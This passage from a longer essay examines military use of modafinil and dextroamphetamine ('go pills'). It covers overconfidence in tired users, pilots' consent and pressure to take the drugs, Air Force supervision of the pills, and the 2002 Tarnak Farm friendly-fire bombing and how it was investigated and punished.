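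Tired people therefore seem to keep a rough sense that they are doing worse, even if they cannot say by how much. They can also underrate themselves. Sundelin and colleagues cite a study of nurses on night shifts who were pessimistic about their reaction times although these had hardly slowed. This sense probably comes partly from effort, because a task that feels hard also feels as if it is going badly. A drug that makes work feel easier could remove that cue in people whose performance it has only partly restored. This would explain overconfidence on modafinil, but not why dextroamphetamine, which also makes people feel more awake, did not have the same effect in the Canadian trial.

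### Feeling safe to drive or fly

Two later experiments involved tasks in which misplaced confidence can kill. In *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving*, Gurtman, Broadbear and Redman (2008) put sleep-deprived volunteers in a driving simulator two hours after they had taken modafinil or a placebo. Drivers kept to their lane better on modafinil, but the drug had less effect on their speed control, their reaction time to a second task and how often they left the road. Drivers also rated their own driving more highly on modafinil, and the researchers thought they might have been overconfident on short trips.

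A driver who notices the car staying in its lane after taking a stimulant has good evidence that their steering has improved, but may wrongly assume that everything else has improved as much. This error matters when a tired person is doing a complicated job.

The Belgian trial described above also tested how well its eleven student pilots could judge their own performance. Before each ten-minute vigilance test, the students marked on a line how well they expected to do, and afterwards they marked how well they thought they had done. On the placebo night, higher ratings tended to go with faster reactions. The correlation was −0.35 for the predictions and −0.47 for the later judgements, where 0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect one. On the modafinil night, Van Cutsem and colleagues found no significant correlation, and they concluded that the students had overestimated themselves.

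The figures do not fully support that conclusion. Average reaction times across the ten test sessions stayed between 318 and 338 milliseconds on modafinil, but ranged from 326 to 383 on placebo. When performance hardly changes, self-ratings have little variation to track, so their correlation with performance will shrink even if people judge themselves just as accurately. Van Cutsem and colleagues recognise this problem.

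A lost correlation is also a loss of resolution, which is different from overconfidence. Showing overconfidence requires subtracting performance from confidence on a common scale, but here performance was measured in milliseconds and confidence by a mark on a line between "poorly" and "extremely well". The students did rate their performance higher on modafinil, at 15.5 against 13.7 on a 21-point scale, but they also performed better.

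The students also said at every session whether they felt safe to fly an aircraft. They answered "no" in 7 percent of sessions on modafinil and 15 percent on placebo. With eleven students and ten sessions each, that is about 8 "no" answers on modafinil and 16 on placebo. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Some students may also have felt safer because they knew which night they had taken the drug.

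Even if the difference is real, the students on modafinil may not have been overrating themselves. They were more vigilant on the drug, so more of them may have been safe to fly. The trial included no flying test, so it cannot show whether they were. It is at least as worrying that four of the eleven never said they were unsafe on the placebo night, despite the group's lapses before dawn. Some of the students may have been too confident without any drug.

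### Taking risks

Confidence becomes dangerous when it changes what people do, but there is even less evidence on risk-taking. A review of fatigue in aviation by Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues lists euphoria and increased self-confidence among the side effects of dextroamphetamine that could cause trouble in a cockpit, and notes that other writers have worried about pilots' judgement. The reviewers knew of no proven case of serious problems in operational personnel. But investigators can rarely prove that a pill caused a bad decision, because the pilot was usually also tired and under pressure, and might have made the same decision without it.

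The same review reports that modafinil improved judgement and risk perception in people who had gone without sleep, mostly for more than 40 hours. The card-game experiment with sleep-deprived volunteers found no such benefit. *Cognitive enhancing effects of modafinil in healthy volunteers* (Turner et al., 2003) found that the drug had no effect on rested people's results in the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which players stake points on their own guesses. If modafinil had made them overconfident, they might have been expected to stake more.

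### How strong the evidence is

The 64-hour experiment gives clear evidence that modafinil can cause overconfidence, and the driving study, by another group, offers some support. The results in rested volunteers and student pilots are compatible with a smaller effect or with none. Van Cutsem and colleagues also cite an experiment in which modafinil left people's confidence unchanged. Overconfidence seems to be a real risk of modafinil in tired people, but its size at the doses air forces use is unknown. The best direct test of dextroamphetamine found no such effect, though it was a single small trial.

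Modafinil appealed to American forces because of its lower risk of abuse, but a policy that ranks stimulants by that risk alone would not account for the risk of overconfidence.

Modafinil reaches its highest concentration in the blood two to four hours after a dose, which is also when Baranski and Pigeau saw the most overconfidence. Someone who takes it at midnight would reach that peak between two and four in the morning, when the body clock is near its lowest point. In the Dutch and Belgian trials, the measured benefit was clearest later, four to six hours after the dose. A person might therefore feel the improvement before most of it arrives. This is only a conjecture, because the benefit in those trials also depended on how badly people on placebo were doing at each hour.

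### Deciding when to stop, check or hand over

Overconfidence does harm by distorting a tired person's judgment about whether to keep working. Suppose officers must hand over their duties when they expect to get fewer than 75 percent of their decisions right. Without a stimulant, one tired officer would get 65 percent right and estimates 68, so he hands over. On modafinil, he would get 72 percent right but estimates 80, so he stays. The drug improves his accuracy by seven points, but it also leads him to stay on duty while his accuracy is below the threshold.

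Whether this does harm depends on who could replace him. If a rested colleague would get 85 percent right, keeping him on duty lowers accuracy by 13 points. If the only other officer is just as tired and has taken nothing, the headquarters is better off keeping him on duty, and his overconfidence has done no harm. The same error is therefore more serious in a headquarters with a second shift than in a single-seat fighter over an ocean, where the pilot cannot hand over to anyone.

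Checking one's work also requires resolution, the ability to tell strong parts from weak ones. An officer who is ten points too confident about everything will check too little but still start with the weakest parts, while one who has lost resolution may check the wrong parts. Doubt also leads people to ask for help. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (2016) points out that advice could help sleep-deprived people compensate for their deficits, and cites studies in which their confidence fell along with their performance. A drug that restores confidence faster than judgement would weaken this reason to ask for help.

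Accurate doubts about one's own performance are useful only if people act on them. Sundelin and colleagues note that drivers who feel sleepy tend to drive worse, but that researchers know less about whether they then stop driving. Their own study and most of the drug trials measured only ratings, not whether people acted on them.

Van Cutsem and colleagues suggest that users might train in judging their own performance on modafinil. A pilot could do this during the trial dose on the ground by estimating a score, doing the task and then seeing the result. One session would not cure overconfidence, but it would give the pilot and the flight surgeon a measure of it, which they cannot get from how awake the pilot feels.

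## Could service members refuse the drugs?

American pilots could usually refuse a go pill, and some did. But a commander could take a pilot off a mission for refusing, and some squadrons flew schedules that their own officers thought impossible without the drug. The Air Force's claim that the pills were voluntary is true in the sense that nobody is known to have forced a pilot to swallow one, but it omits the possible consequences of refusing.

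### What pilots signed

Around 2002, a pilot who wanted go pills first signed a form headed "Informed Consent for Operational Use of Dexedrine". The full text is in the Naval Strike and Air Warfare Center's guide for flight surgeons, *Performance Maintenance During Continuous Flight Operations* (2000). The pilot acknowledged that the FDA had not approved Dexedrine for managing fatigue, and that taking it was not required and was the pilot's decision alone. The form also included the sentence "Neither can I be punished if I decide not to take Dexedrine."

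The next sentence weakened that promise. If a pilot declined the drug when its use seemed "indicated", the commander might have to decide, for safety reasons and on the flight surgeon's advice, whether the pilot "should be considered unfit to fly a given mission".

That is the Navy's copy, but the Air Force seems to have used the same form or a very similar one. The Toronto Star's *U.S. Pilots Stay Up Taking 'Uppers'* (2002), an article on Air Force pilots in Afghanistan, quoted the same title and nearly the same warning. The journalist Bonné quoted the sentence about the FDA in his January 2003 account of the Air Force's programme for MSNBC.

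The warning may have meant only that a commander should ground a pilot who is too tired to fly safely, as any commander should. But pilots usually take go pills hours into a flight, when it is too late to ground them. The commander therefore has to predict before take-off, when the pilot may still be fresh, whether that pilot will become unsafe without the drug. If the warning also covered that prediction, the form allowed a commander to ground a rested pilot for declining to bring the tablets.

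The form also informed pilots poorly. It described the drug as a treatment for "chronic fatigue", which the same guide defines as a medical or psychological problem such as depression. The guide uses "operational fatigue" for the effects of lost sleep and disrupted body clocks on aircrew. The form listed side effects including insomnia and euphoria and warned of addiction, but it did not mention naps, caffeine or a relief pilot as alternatives. Flight surgeons also had to brief each pilot in person, and a good briefing could have filled these gaps.

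### What pilots and officials said

Air Force officials described taking the pills as the pilot's free choice. In *Program keeps pilots awake, alert*, Elliott (2003) interviewed Colonel Tom Hyde for the service's own news agency. Hyde said that pilots decided before a long mission whether to bring the pills and decided again in the air whether to take one, though he added that bringing them was "advisable". Another colonel, Peter Demitry, told Bonné that the pilot alone decided, in the privacy of the cockpit.

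Unnamed Air Force insiders disagreed, telling the Toronto Star that pilots did not really have a choice, though the newspaper gave no case of a commander grounding someone who refused. Lawyers for two Air National Guard pilots who had bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan also said that the military had pressured their clients into taking the drug. The pilots faced a possible court martial, which gave their lawyers an obvious reason to make that claim.

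The best evidence that pilots could refuse the drugs is that some did. Stars and Stripes, the newspaper for American forces, described a 13-hour flight by a fighter squadron in early 2002. One captain, alone in his F-16, took two pills at a prearranged time, but many of his fellow pilots decided they did not need any. The flight was to a base in Florida, however, and refusing may have been harder in a war.

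### Four kinds of pressure

A pilot can be under pressure from a direct order, a penalty for refusing, comrades who depend on him, or a schedule that nobody could fly without the drug. Promising not to punish refusal relieves only some of this pressure.

None of these accounts describes a commander ordering a pilot to take a go pill, but some commanders ordered pilots to carry them. In the 1991 Gulf War, the commander of one F-15 fighter squadron required pilots to carry Dexedrine on every flight but let them decide whether to take it. He discouraged them from using it if they did not need it, and took it himself only on the long flight to Saudi Arabia, when he thought he would otherwise have fallen asleep. Even so, a pilot ordered to carry the drug knows that his commander thinks he should take it if he becomes drowsy.

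The available example of a plain order to take medicine involves another drug. *Enhanced Warfighters* (Lin, Mehlman and Abney, 2013) cites a Marine's autobiographical account of the same war, in which a staff sergeant tells his platoon that they will take a pill against nerve gas at each of three daily formations.

Under the consent form, a pilot who refused the drug could lose the mission. That is not a punishment in military law, but pilots spend years earning the right to fly, and Lin and colleagues find it hard to imagine that many would give up a mission over a tablet. The form also left open how often pilots could decline before it affected their careers.

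Pressure from comrades is the hardest kind to document, because it can be unspoken. The nearest example is the flight of fighters, mentioned above, that diverted to England because some of its pilots could not stay awake. The F-15 pilot who told that story to Cornum and colleagues had just explained that some pilots refused go pills, saying they did not need them. He implied that the sleepy pilots were the ones who had refused. Either way, the whole flight had to land with them, and a pilot who remembers that may find it hard to refuse next time. Admitting to tiredness can also be embarrassing. The Navy's guide suggests that a flight surgeon can help an exhausted pilot "save face" by grounding him, so he does not have to tell the operations officer that he is too tired to fly.

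The F-15 squadron is also the clearest example of pressure from a schedule. It had 35 pilots, the fewest of any F-15 squadron in the war, but flew the most hours. On some days crews flew for 13 or 14 hours and had at most six to eight hours off before flying again the next day. The operations officer thought the schedule could have caused five to ten accidents, although none happened. He said pilots do not like taking drugs, but the squadron "just had to have it". His commander denied that anyone had added missions because the pills were available. Both men may have been right, because a schedule can come to depend on a drug without anyone planning it.

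Stimulant use in the Gulf War ranged from 3 percent of pilots in some units to 96 percent in others, and was highest in units that flew long combat patrols. This range suggests that whether pilots took the drug depended more on their unit and its missions than on personal preference, though commanders' attitudes may explain some of the variation. A decade later, according to *Drugs In Air Force*, many in the service saw stimulants as a prerequisite for all-night patrols and bombing runs across oceans.

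Some units flew long missions without go pills. An after-action report released by GulfLINK (1996), the Pentagon's archive on the Gulf War, records that medical staff for slower aircraft with several crew members considered the pills because of the long hours at night, but decided that the risks outweighed the benefits. They were particularly worried that crews would come to depend on dextroamphetamine. In 2003 the Air Force authorised the pills only for fighter and bomber crews, because commanders could put extra pilots on tankers and transports. Navy fliers mostly drank coffee, and had used the pills only three times in the two years since the Navy allowed them, according to *Navy* (2003), an item on Military.com. The pressure on pilots to take the pills therefore depended partly on factors they had no say in, namely how many pilots their commander had and where the aircraft were based.

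Service members could also feel pressure not to take the drugs. General Merrill McPeak, who banned the pills after the Gulf War, told ABC News, in *U.S. Combat Pilots on Speed*, that anyone who needed a pill to face something tough was "in the wrong business". A pilot whose squadron mates agreed with McPeak might have hesitated to ask for one.

### When the law allows compulsory medicine

American law has sometimes let the military give troops medicine without their consent. The main precedents concern protection against chemical and biological weapons, and none involved a stimulant.

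Before the 1991 war, the Pentagon expected Iraq to use such weapons and wanted to give troops two products. One was pyridostigmine bromide, a tablet to protect against nerve agents, which the FDA had approved only for a muscle disease. The other was a vaccine against botulism, which it had not approved for anything. The Pentagon said that it could not feasibly obtain consent from everyone and asked for a waiver. In 1990 the FDA issued an interim rule allowing one under five conditions, which Lin and colleagues summarise:

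- the troops were in combat or under immediate threat of it;
- letting some of them refuse would endanger national security and the troops' own interests;
- obtaining consent was not feasible;
- no other treatment was available;
- an ethics review board had approved the request.

In *Doe v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal court upheld the rule as constitutional and within the FDA's powers. Congress tightened the law in 1998. Under 10 USC 1107(f), the Pentagon must obtain consent before it gives troops an experimental drug, or an approved drug for an unapproved use, and only the President can waive that requirement. Under a 1999 executive order, a waiver required a written finding that obtaining consent was not feasible, was against the service member's interests or was not in the interests of national security.

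In the anthrax vaccine cases, by contrast, the Pentagon maintained that the FDA had approved the vaccine, so it treated vaccination as an ordinary order and prosecuted refusals as disobedience. Military judges presumed that the order was lawful and treated its lawfulness as a question for the judge alone, which kept evidence about the vaccine's safety and usefulness from the jury. The Pentagon won every military court challenge that Lin and colleagues describe. In a civilian court, however, the federal judge in *Doe v. Rumsfeld* stopped compulsory vaccination in 2003 and again in 2004, because the FDA had not properly approved the vaccine for use against inhaled anthrax and the President had not waived the consent requirement.

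The 1998 statute seems the most relevant of these to go pills, because pilots signed a form stating that the FDA had not approved Dexedrine for fatigue. If the statute applies, a commander could not lawfully order a pilot to take the drug without a presidential waiver. The statute may not apply when a doctor prescribes the drug to one willing patient, since doctors often prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses. But such a prescription depends on the patient's agreement, so a commander could not use it to force a pilot to take the drug.

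The arguments for compulsory protection also do not transfer easily to stimulants. Troops could not have protected themselves from botulism, but a tired pilot can sleep. The condition that no other treatment be available would therefore rule out most uses of go pills. The main exception would be a single-seat pilot who is already in the air.

### Can a pilot facing a 35-hour sortie consent?

The 35-hour B-2 sorties of 2003 are a good test of the main ethical positions because everyone knew in advance that the crews would get tired.

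Goodley (2020), in *Pharmacological performance enhancement and the military*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, doubts that soldiers can consent freely. Goodley, a serving British Army officer, argues that they will feel coerced by their superiors even if no one intends it. Refusing may harm their careers or shift work onto friends, and specialists essential to the mission, such as front-line pilots, are even less free to refuse. Secrecy can also keep soldiers from learning what they are agreeing to. In 1990–91 Britain classified its vaccination programme to hide it from Iraq, and many British soldiers never really understood which vaccines they had received.

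One possible solution is what Goodley calls "occupational consent", under which people may refuse but then cannot do the job. For example, British surgeons who perform certain procedures must have a hepatitis B vaccination. The American consent form worked in much the same way, but it applied to individual missions rather than the whole job. Goodley doubts that British health and safety law would extend to performance-enhancing drugs. The case for occupational consent is also weaker for pilots, because a surgeon's vaccination protects patients from infection, while a go pill makes up for sleep that a different schedule might have allowed.

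Goodley would still permit drugs in unforeseen emergencies where lives are at stake, on planned missions of exceptional strategic importance, and to restore people to their normal performance. Her example of such a mission is the British bombing of the runway at Port Stanley in 1982, a round trip of nearly 8,000 miles that took 16 hours. A 35-hour strike on the first night of a war might qualify, if the gains had approval at the highest level and the crew had trained with the drug. The twentieth such strike probably would not. Yet a go pill that only restores a tired pilot to normal performance would fall under her third exception on any night of the campaign. The limit there would have to come from her warning that drug use must not become routine or make up for poor planning, which is much harder to enforce than a list of permitted missions.

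Lin and colleagues put less weight on consent because they think a pilot's signed consent does less to justify giving a drug than a hospital patient's does. They therefore rely more on other safeguards. They ask for a legitimate military purpose, necessity, benefits that outweigh the risks, and superiors who answer for the decision, among other conditions. A drug is necessary only if no other means offers a better balance of benefit and risk.

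Necessity is a separate test from whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Suppose, using invented figures, that fatigue would cause 30 crashes in every 10,000 of these sorties without the pill and 10 with it, and that the pill's side effects would cause another 5. The pill would halve crashes, from 30 to 15, so its benefits would outweigh its risks. But if planned naps alone would reduce crashes to 10, the pill would not be necessary. The B-2 carries two pilots, so one can sleep, and crews flew many of the longer sorties in 2003 without dextroamphetamine. A commander who wanted every B-2 crew to take it would have trouble showing that it was necessary. The case would be stronger for a single-seat fighter, though someone would still have to explain why the mission needed that aircraft, from that base, at that hour. Hilary Jaeger, whom Lin and colleagues quote, warns that it is easy to blur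 "operational necessity and administrative convenience".

The philosopher Michael Gross goes further, arguing that in war the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to ask soldiers for consent, who should explain why commanders cannot simply give an order. A civilian who refuses a vaccine risks mainly his own life, but soldiers who refuse can destroy a fighting force. Gross would allow commanders to give even unproven protective drugs without consent if the drugs are militarily necessary, are no more dangerous than other military risks, and have risks that all the troops share fairly. Lin and colleagues add that training already changes recruits profoundly and injures many of them, so they see little reason to forbid a reasonably safe pill that could do the same job.

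This argument has some force for the bomber pilot. A pilot who falls asleep endangers the other pilot, the tanker crews who refuel them and people on the ground, so a duty to be fit to fly is reasonable. But a pilot can meet that duty by sleeping on board or letting a rested pilot take over. Modafinil did little for some of the Belgian students, so it may not make a particular pilot fit, and a rule that everyone must take it would expose pilots it barely helps to side effects. Gross's fairness condition is also a problem, because the risks of go pills fall on the few who fly very long missions.

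Enlistment also does not settle whether service members could refuse the drugs. Some ethicists suggest that recruits who are told of such risks and still enlist have consented in advance. Lin and colleagues reply that this reasoning would let commanders demand anything, and that a general warning about death in combat does not justify ordering a suicide mission.

The timing of a pilot's choice matters as much as the wording of the consent form. Before take-off, a relief pilot can step in, so refusing need not endanger anyone, but the commander is nearby and can take the pilot off the flight. Twenty hours later, no one can force the pilot to take a pill, but if neither pilot on board has slept, the only alternative may be to fly on exhausted. A squadron that wants a meaningful answer would have to ask before take-off, with a rested replacement available and no penalty for refusing.

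## Who supervised the drugs, and who answered for the Tarnak Farm bombing?

After 1996, doctors and commanders in the US Air Force closely supervised the supply of go pills, but they learned little about how the pills affected pilots' decisions. In 2002 a pilot who had taken one bombed Canadian troops at Tarnak Farm, near Kandahar. The Air Force had approved the drug and scheduled the long mission, but the penalties it announced were for that pilot and his flight leader.

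### Steps in issuing a go pill

When the Air Force brought the pills back in 1996, it allowed them only in aircraft with a single pilot. According to *Critical Knowledge Gaps Concerning Pharmacological Fatigue Countermeasures* (Saltzgaber and Miller, 2003), a review for the service's research laboratory, pilots could have them on deployment flights of more than eight hours and on shorter missions that took off during their normal hours of sleep. B-2s have two pilots, so their crews went without on missions of 20 to 36 hours in the 1999 Kosovo war. A B-2 pilot complained at a review the next year that crews had to refuel in mid-air several times, sometimes when their body clocks were at a low point. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for American fighters and bombers, later extended the pills to long bomber missions.

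A squadron that wanted the pills needed its flight surgeon to review the mission and draw up a plan for using them, Bonné reported. The unit's commander also had to approve, according to Stars and Stripes. Each pilot then tried the drug on the ground and recorded its effects, and doctors barred anyone with unusual side effects from taking it again. Pilots who went ahead signed the consent form described above. Shortly before take-off, the flight surgeon handed out four to six tablets, depending on the mission. After landing, the surgeon collected the unused ones and accounted for every tablet on a sheet.

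Each tablet contained 5 mg. The usual dose was 5 to 10 mg, and doctors advised pilots to leave four hours between doses. Six tablets came to 30 mg, the amount Caldwell's helicopter pilots took in one night in the trials that found a benefit.

These rules covered the supply of the drug much more than its use. Once airborne, pilots could "self-regulate" their doses, according to Dawn's *US pilots are drugged, says report* (2002), which cited London's Independent. Some squadrons agreed beforehand on when to take the drug, but Bonné found that other officers resisted any standard schedule because they wanted pilots to be free to manage their own sleep.

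The Air Force may also have issued the pills more casually than officials described. Harry Schmidt, the pilot who bombed the Canadians, told Chicago Magazine that he and his colleagues got a plastic bag of several tablets from the base pharmacy whenever they needed them. He said the Air Force "gave them to us like they were nothing". Schmidt had good reason to make the programme sound careless, and the pharmacy could have counted the tablets before bagging them. Still, he did not describe a flight surgeon handing out pills before each flight.

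### Earlier wars and the Navy

In Vietnam, many Americans had dextroamphetamine with no doctor nearby. Washingtonian's *The Importance of Being Stoned in Vietnam* (1968) reported that the US Army put packets of it in field soldiers' survival kits, in amounts the article described as too small to be dangerous. A soldier with a kit could presumably take the tablets when he liked, as the Cobra pilot quoted earlier did.

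Control was tighter by the 1991 Gulf War, when flight surgeons issued amphetamine case by case under the direction of squadron commanders. Even so, Bonné reports, they found that some pilots exceeded their doses and took the pills routinely when flying. In a survey of Air Force pilots from that war, 17 percent called themselves regular users, according to *Navy*. The Air Force therefore had reason to count tablets and collect leftovers after 1996.

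The Navy was slower to adopt the pills. Its doctors approved a programme in 2000, but Bonné reports that naval aviators first used Dexedrine in November 2002, more than a year into the war in Afghanistan. By early 2003, the Navy was tightening its controls further. Charles Sipe, a retired captain who had flown patrols of 10 to 12 hours during the Cold War, told Bonné that nobody had ever suggested he take anything. He said a pilot who is too tired to fly should not take a pill to last longer.

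Sipe's aircraft, the P-3 Orion, is a large patrol plane with several crew members, so his experience is a poor guide to flying a fighter alone at night. The services' consent forms were apparently much alike, so the difference between the services probably came more from their missions and habits than from their written rules. That difference does not show that Air Force fighter pilots could have managed on coffee.

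### Which controls had evidence behind them?

The dose limit had the best support because the trials described earlier had tested similar amounts, though they tested the effect on flying rather than on decisions to attack.

The ground trial could reveal nausea or jitters before they became dangerous. It seems to have caught few problems. Lieutenant Colonel Diane Ritter, who oversaw aerospace medicine at an American fighter base in Italy, told Stars and Stripes that she had never seen anyone react badly. But a trial on a rested pilot on the ground cannot show how the drug will affect that pilot's decisions after six hours in a cockpit at night.

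Counting tablets obviously makes it harder to hoard them or take too many. Requiring approval from both the commander and the flight surgeon is a weaker protection than it sounds, because the commander wants the mission flown and the surgeon works with the same unit. In Schmidt's squadron, the deployed commander was also Schmidt's flight leader and was taking the pills himself.

Nobody in the Air Force seems to have tracked outcomes systematically. Cornum and colleagues admitted in 1997 that they could not determine how amphetamine affected safety because of a lack of reports. They still argued "with some degree of certainty" that it had done no harm, because no accident investigation had found amphetamine to be a factor and no pilot had been using it during any major Gulf War accident. The evidence that no pilot was using it is stronger than the investigations' findings, since investigators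 can rarely prove that a pill changed a decision.

Air Force officials made the same argument after Tarnak Farm. They said investigators had never found that the pill contributed to an accident, while one Air Force study had found that fatigue was a factor in 101 accidents between 1977 and 1997. This comparison shows that fatigue is dangerous, but judging the pill would require accident rates for similar missions with and without it, which the officials did not give.

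The Air Force already had part of the data it needed, because its tablet sheets recorded how many pills each pilot had used on each flight. Someone could have compared those records with navigation errors, near misses and weapons releases. *Dextroamphetamine use during B-2 combat missions*, which appeared two years after Tarnak Farm, came closest to such a comparison. It noted a "paucity of combat data" but had no independent measure of pilots' decisions.

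Between July 2000 and June 2001, Saltzgaber and Miller looked for gaps in the research on dextroamphetamine. They searched ten databases for work published since 1980 and found 21 relevant studies. Seven dealt with cognition or judgement, but none with visual perception or night vision goggles. Less than a year after they finished, a pilot who had taken dextroamphetamine looked through night vision goggles at rifle and anti-tank fire on a training range and thought someone was shooting at his flight.

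### The night of the bombing

Schmidt and Major William Umbach flew F-16s for the 170th Fighter Squadron of the Illinois Air National Guard, which deployed to the Gulf region in March 2002. Umbach commanded the deployed squadron and led the two-aircraft flight that night, with Schmidt as his wingman. Schmidt had been an F-18 instructor in the Navy and was his squadron's weapons and tactics officer, according to *Schmidt v. United States Air Force* (Scott, 2007), a federal judge's ruling on a lawsuit Schmidt later brought.

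On 17 April the two men flew a long patrol over Afghanistan. Both were using go pills, and Schmidt took one about an hour before he saw the gunfire, according to an ABC report cited in AVweb's *…As "Go Pills" Fuel Military Pilots*. At about 9 p.m. Universal Time (1:30 a.m. in Afghanistan), they had been flying for six hours and were heading back to base.

Below the F-16s, Canadian soldiers from the 3rd Battalion of Princess Patricia's Canadian Light Infantry were training at Tarnak Farm, a former al-Qaeda camp that the coalition had turned into a firing range. They were practising with weapons that ranged from pistols to shoulder-fired anti-tank rockets. The *Final Report* of Canada's own Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry concluded that none of this fire threatened the F-16s at the height they were crossing the area.

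The pilots thought the gunfire might be aimed at them. They reported it to the controllers aboard an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft, and got permission to work out exactly where it was coming from. Schmidt then asked to fire his cannon. Kozaryn (2002) reports in *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident* that the controllers told him to stand by. Umbach also urged caution: "Let's just make sure that it's, that it's not friendlies, is all."

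Schmidt had been descending for a closer look. An Air Force reconstruction later showed him below 10,000 feet, under the minimum altitude for coalition aircraft, and slowing to 237 knots as he turned more tightly over the range. Umbach was circling higher and farther out.

At 9.25 p.m. the AWACS controller ordered the pilots to hold fire and asked for more details. Schmidt replied that he could see men on a road and what looked like artillery firing at the pilots. He said he was "rolling in in self-defense" and released a laser-guided 500-pound bomb, which killed four Canadians and injured eight. Shortly after he reported a direct hit, the controller told the pilots to leave because the troops were friendly.

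Accounts differ on how long Schmidt had to take in the order. Go Flight Medicine's *Tarnak Farm* (2014), an article on an aviation medicine website, says that he declared self-defence four seconds after the controller said "hold fire" and dropped the bomb 35 seconds after that. The New York Times reported that about a minute passed between the order and the declaration, and that Schmidt saw another burst of fire in that time. If the shorter version is right, he may have already made up his mind when the order came, but he still had 35 seconds after the declaration to turn away.

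### What the two boards found

Two boards investigated the bombing. An American and a Canadian general jointly led the coalition's board, while a retired Canadian general, Maurice Baril, chaired Canada's. The boards shared raw evidence but analysed it separately.

Both boards put the main blame on the pilots. Lieutenant General Michael DeLong of US Central Command announced in June 2002 that the coalition board had found the cause was the pilots' failure to exercise "appropriate flight discipline", which led them to break the rules of engagement. The board also found failings in their immediate chain of command, but called these contributing factors rather than causes. The Canadian board considered the pilots' actions the primary cause and cleared the soldiers on the ground of any blame.

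In its *Detailed Findings*, the Canadian Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry criticised the squadron's mission planning for needlessly filtering out airspace information that might have prevented the bombing. As a result, neither the F-16 pilots nor the AWACS crew knew about the range. Schmidt expected enemy fire and mistook an infantry section for an anti-aircraft weapon. He then failed to mark the spot properly with his targeting equipment, so he could not send its coordinates. With the coordinates, the AWACS crew or the air operations centre on the ground might have matched the fire to the Canadian exercise. The board thought the attack might have been prevented if the pilots had made a complete report and the crew of either aircraft had known about the range.

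Neither board publicly named dextroamphetamine as a cause. The investigation established that both pilots had been taking it, but DeLong did not mention it when he announced the coalition's findings. The Canadian board did not mention it in the censored summary that Canada released, or in its detailed findings on how the bombing happened. The official public explanation was undisciplined flying and missing information, though these omissions do not show that the boards had ruled the drug out.

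### The defence

In September 2002 the Air Force charged both pilots with involuntary manslaughter, aggravated assault and dereliction of duty. At a preliminary hearing in January 2003, their lawyers argued that the men had reacted reasonably to an apparent attack, and that if their judgement had been poor, the Air Force's pills were to blame. Go Flight Medicine calls these arguments contradictory, but lawyers may offer a second argument in case the first fails. Both arguments directed attention to what senior officers had done before the flight.

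Schmidt had some grounds for expecting an attack. By his account, briefers had warned the pilots that the Taliban had converted rocket launchers to fire at aircraft as high as 56,000 feet, but no one had mentioned a Canadian exercise. Brigadier General Stephen Sargeant, who had led the American side of the investigation, was unconvinced. He told the hearing that the recordings contained no defensive calls between the pilots and no sense of urgency, and that pilots who felt threatened were supposed to leave the area.

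Schmidt's lawyers made the fullest version of the argument about the drug in July 2004, in *Appeal of Nonjudicial Punishment* (Gittins, Moushon and Key, 2004). Their expert, Dr Lipman, believed that amphetamine had made Schmidt misjudge how long the firing lasted and act sooner than he otherwise would have. The lawyers also said that the consent form should have warned pilots against taking the drug while operating vehicles or doing anything hazardous, a warning that would have ruled out the use for which the Air Force issued the pills.

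The lawyers' complaint about the pills was part of a larger one about the schedule. Colonel David Nichols, who had commanded a fighter group, had advised General Hal Hornburg, the head of Air Combat Command, that missions into Afghanistan broke the service's limits on working hours for pilots flying alone. According to the lawyers, Hornburg did nothing, and his command relied on amphetamines to keep the pilots awake. They suggested that the Air Force was flying such long missions partly to avoid leaving the tactical air war to the Navy's carriers. Hornburg would also hear Schmidt's appeal, and the lawyers questioned whether he could judge a case in which his own decisions were at issue.

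The appeal is advocacy, and Gittins and his colleagues left out whatever did not help their client. But some of their complaint matches the official findings. Both boards accepted that there had been failings other than the pilots', and the Canadian board confirmed that nobody had told the pilots about the range. The commander in the case had assigned an Air Force officer to help the defence, and that officer also concluded that the accident resulted from a failure to notify the air command of the exercise.

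### The penalties

In March 2003 the officer who had presided over the hearing recommended dropping the criminal charges. Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson, who commanded the Eighth Air Force, decided that June not to court-martial either pilot. He reprimanded Umbach for his failures as flight leader and recommended that the Air Force let him retire, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF won't court-martial F-16 pilots*. He offered Schmidt nonjudicial punishment, in which a commander decides the case without a trial. Schmidt refused and demanded a court martial. Carlson then referred him for trial, but only for dereliction of duty, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot referred to court-martial*.

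A year later, before any trial, Schmidt changed his mind and accepted the nonjudicial procedure. Carlson heard him for an hour and found him guilty of dereliction of duty in July 2004. The U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident* gives the penalty as a written reprimand and the loss of $5,672 in pay. Schmidt would no longer fly Air Force aircraft but could stay in the Air National Guard. The fine was the largest the procedure allowed, but Carlson could also have confined him to quarters for 30 days.

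Carlson's reprimand was much harsher than the fine. He accused Schmidt of arrogance and of using self-defence as "an excuse to wage your own war". The Air Force published the full reprimand online, although it had not published Umbach's. Schmidt lost his appeal in less than two weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *"Friendly Fire" Pilot Loses Appeal*. He later sued over the reprimand's release, which he said had cost him jobs, and lost in 2007.

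His lawyers also noticed an inconsistency. Carlson blamed Schmidt for ignoring Umbach's warning about friendly troops but, according to the lawyers, reprimanded Umbach for having given "no direction". Carlson may have meant that Umbach's remark was too weak for a leader, but that Schmidt, as his wingman, should still have heeded it. Either way, he was judging what the two men had said and done in the air. The allegations against Schmidt were that he had not made sure the target was hostile, had not followed his leader's direction and had not stood by when told to. None of them required Carlson to decide whether the Air Force should have given Schmidt the pill.

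### Did the pill make a difference?

Experts disagreed at the time about whether amphetamine had impaired the pilots. Charles Schuster, a pharmacologist who had led the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told the New York Times that 5 to 10 mg would, if anything, have improved their performance, and he blamed lack of sleep. Jon Morgenstern, an addiction researcher at Columbia University, replied that the controlled trials could not show how the drug affects a split-second decision under stress. He thought it might have made the pilots feel more threatened.

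The trials described earlier support Schuster on flying skill. Caldwell's pilots flew about an hour after each dose, which is roughly the interval between Schmidt's pill and the gunfire. The Canadian laboratory experiment also found no overconfidence in people who took dextroamphetamine. But Morgenstern is right that nobody in those studies had to decide whether flashes on the ground were an attack.

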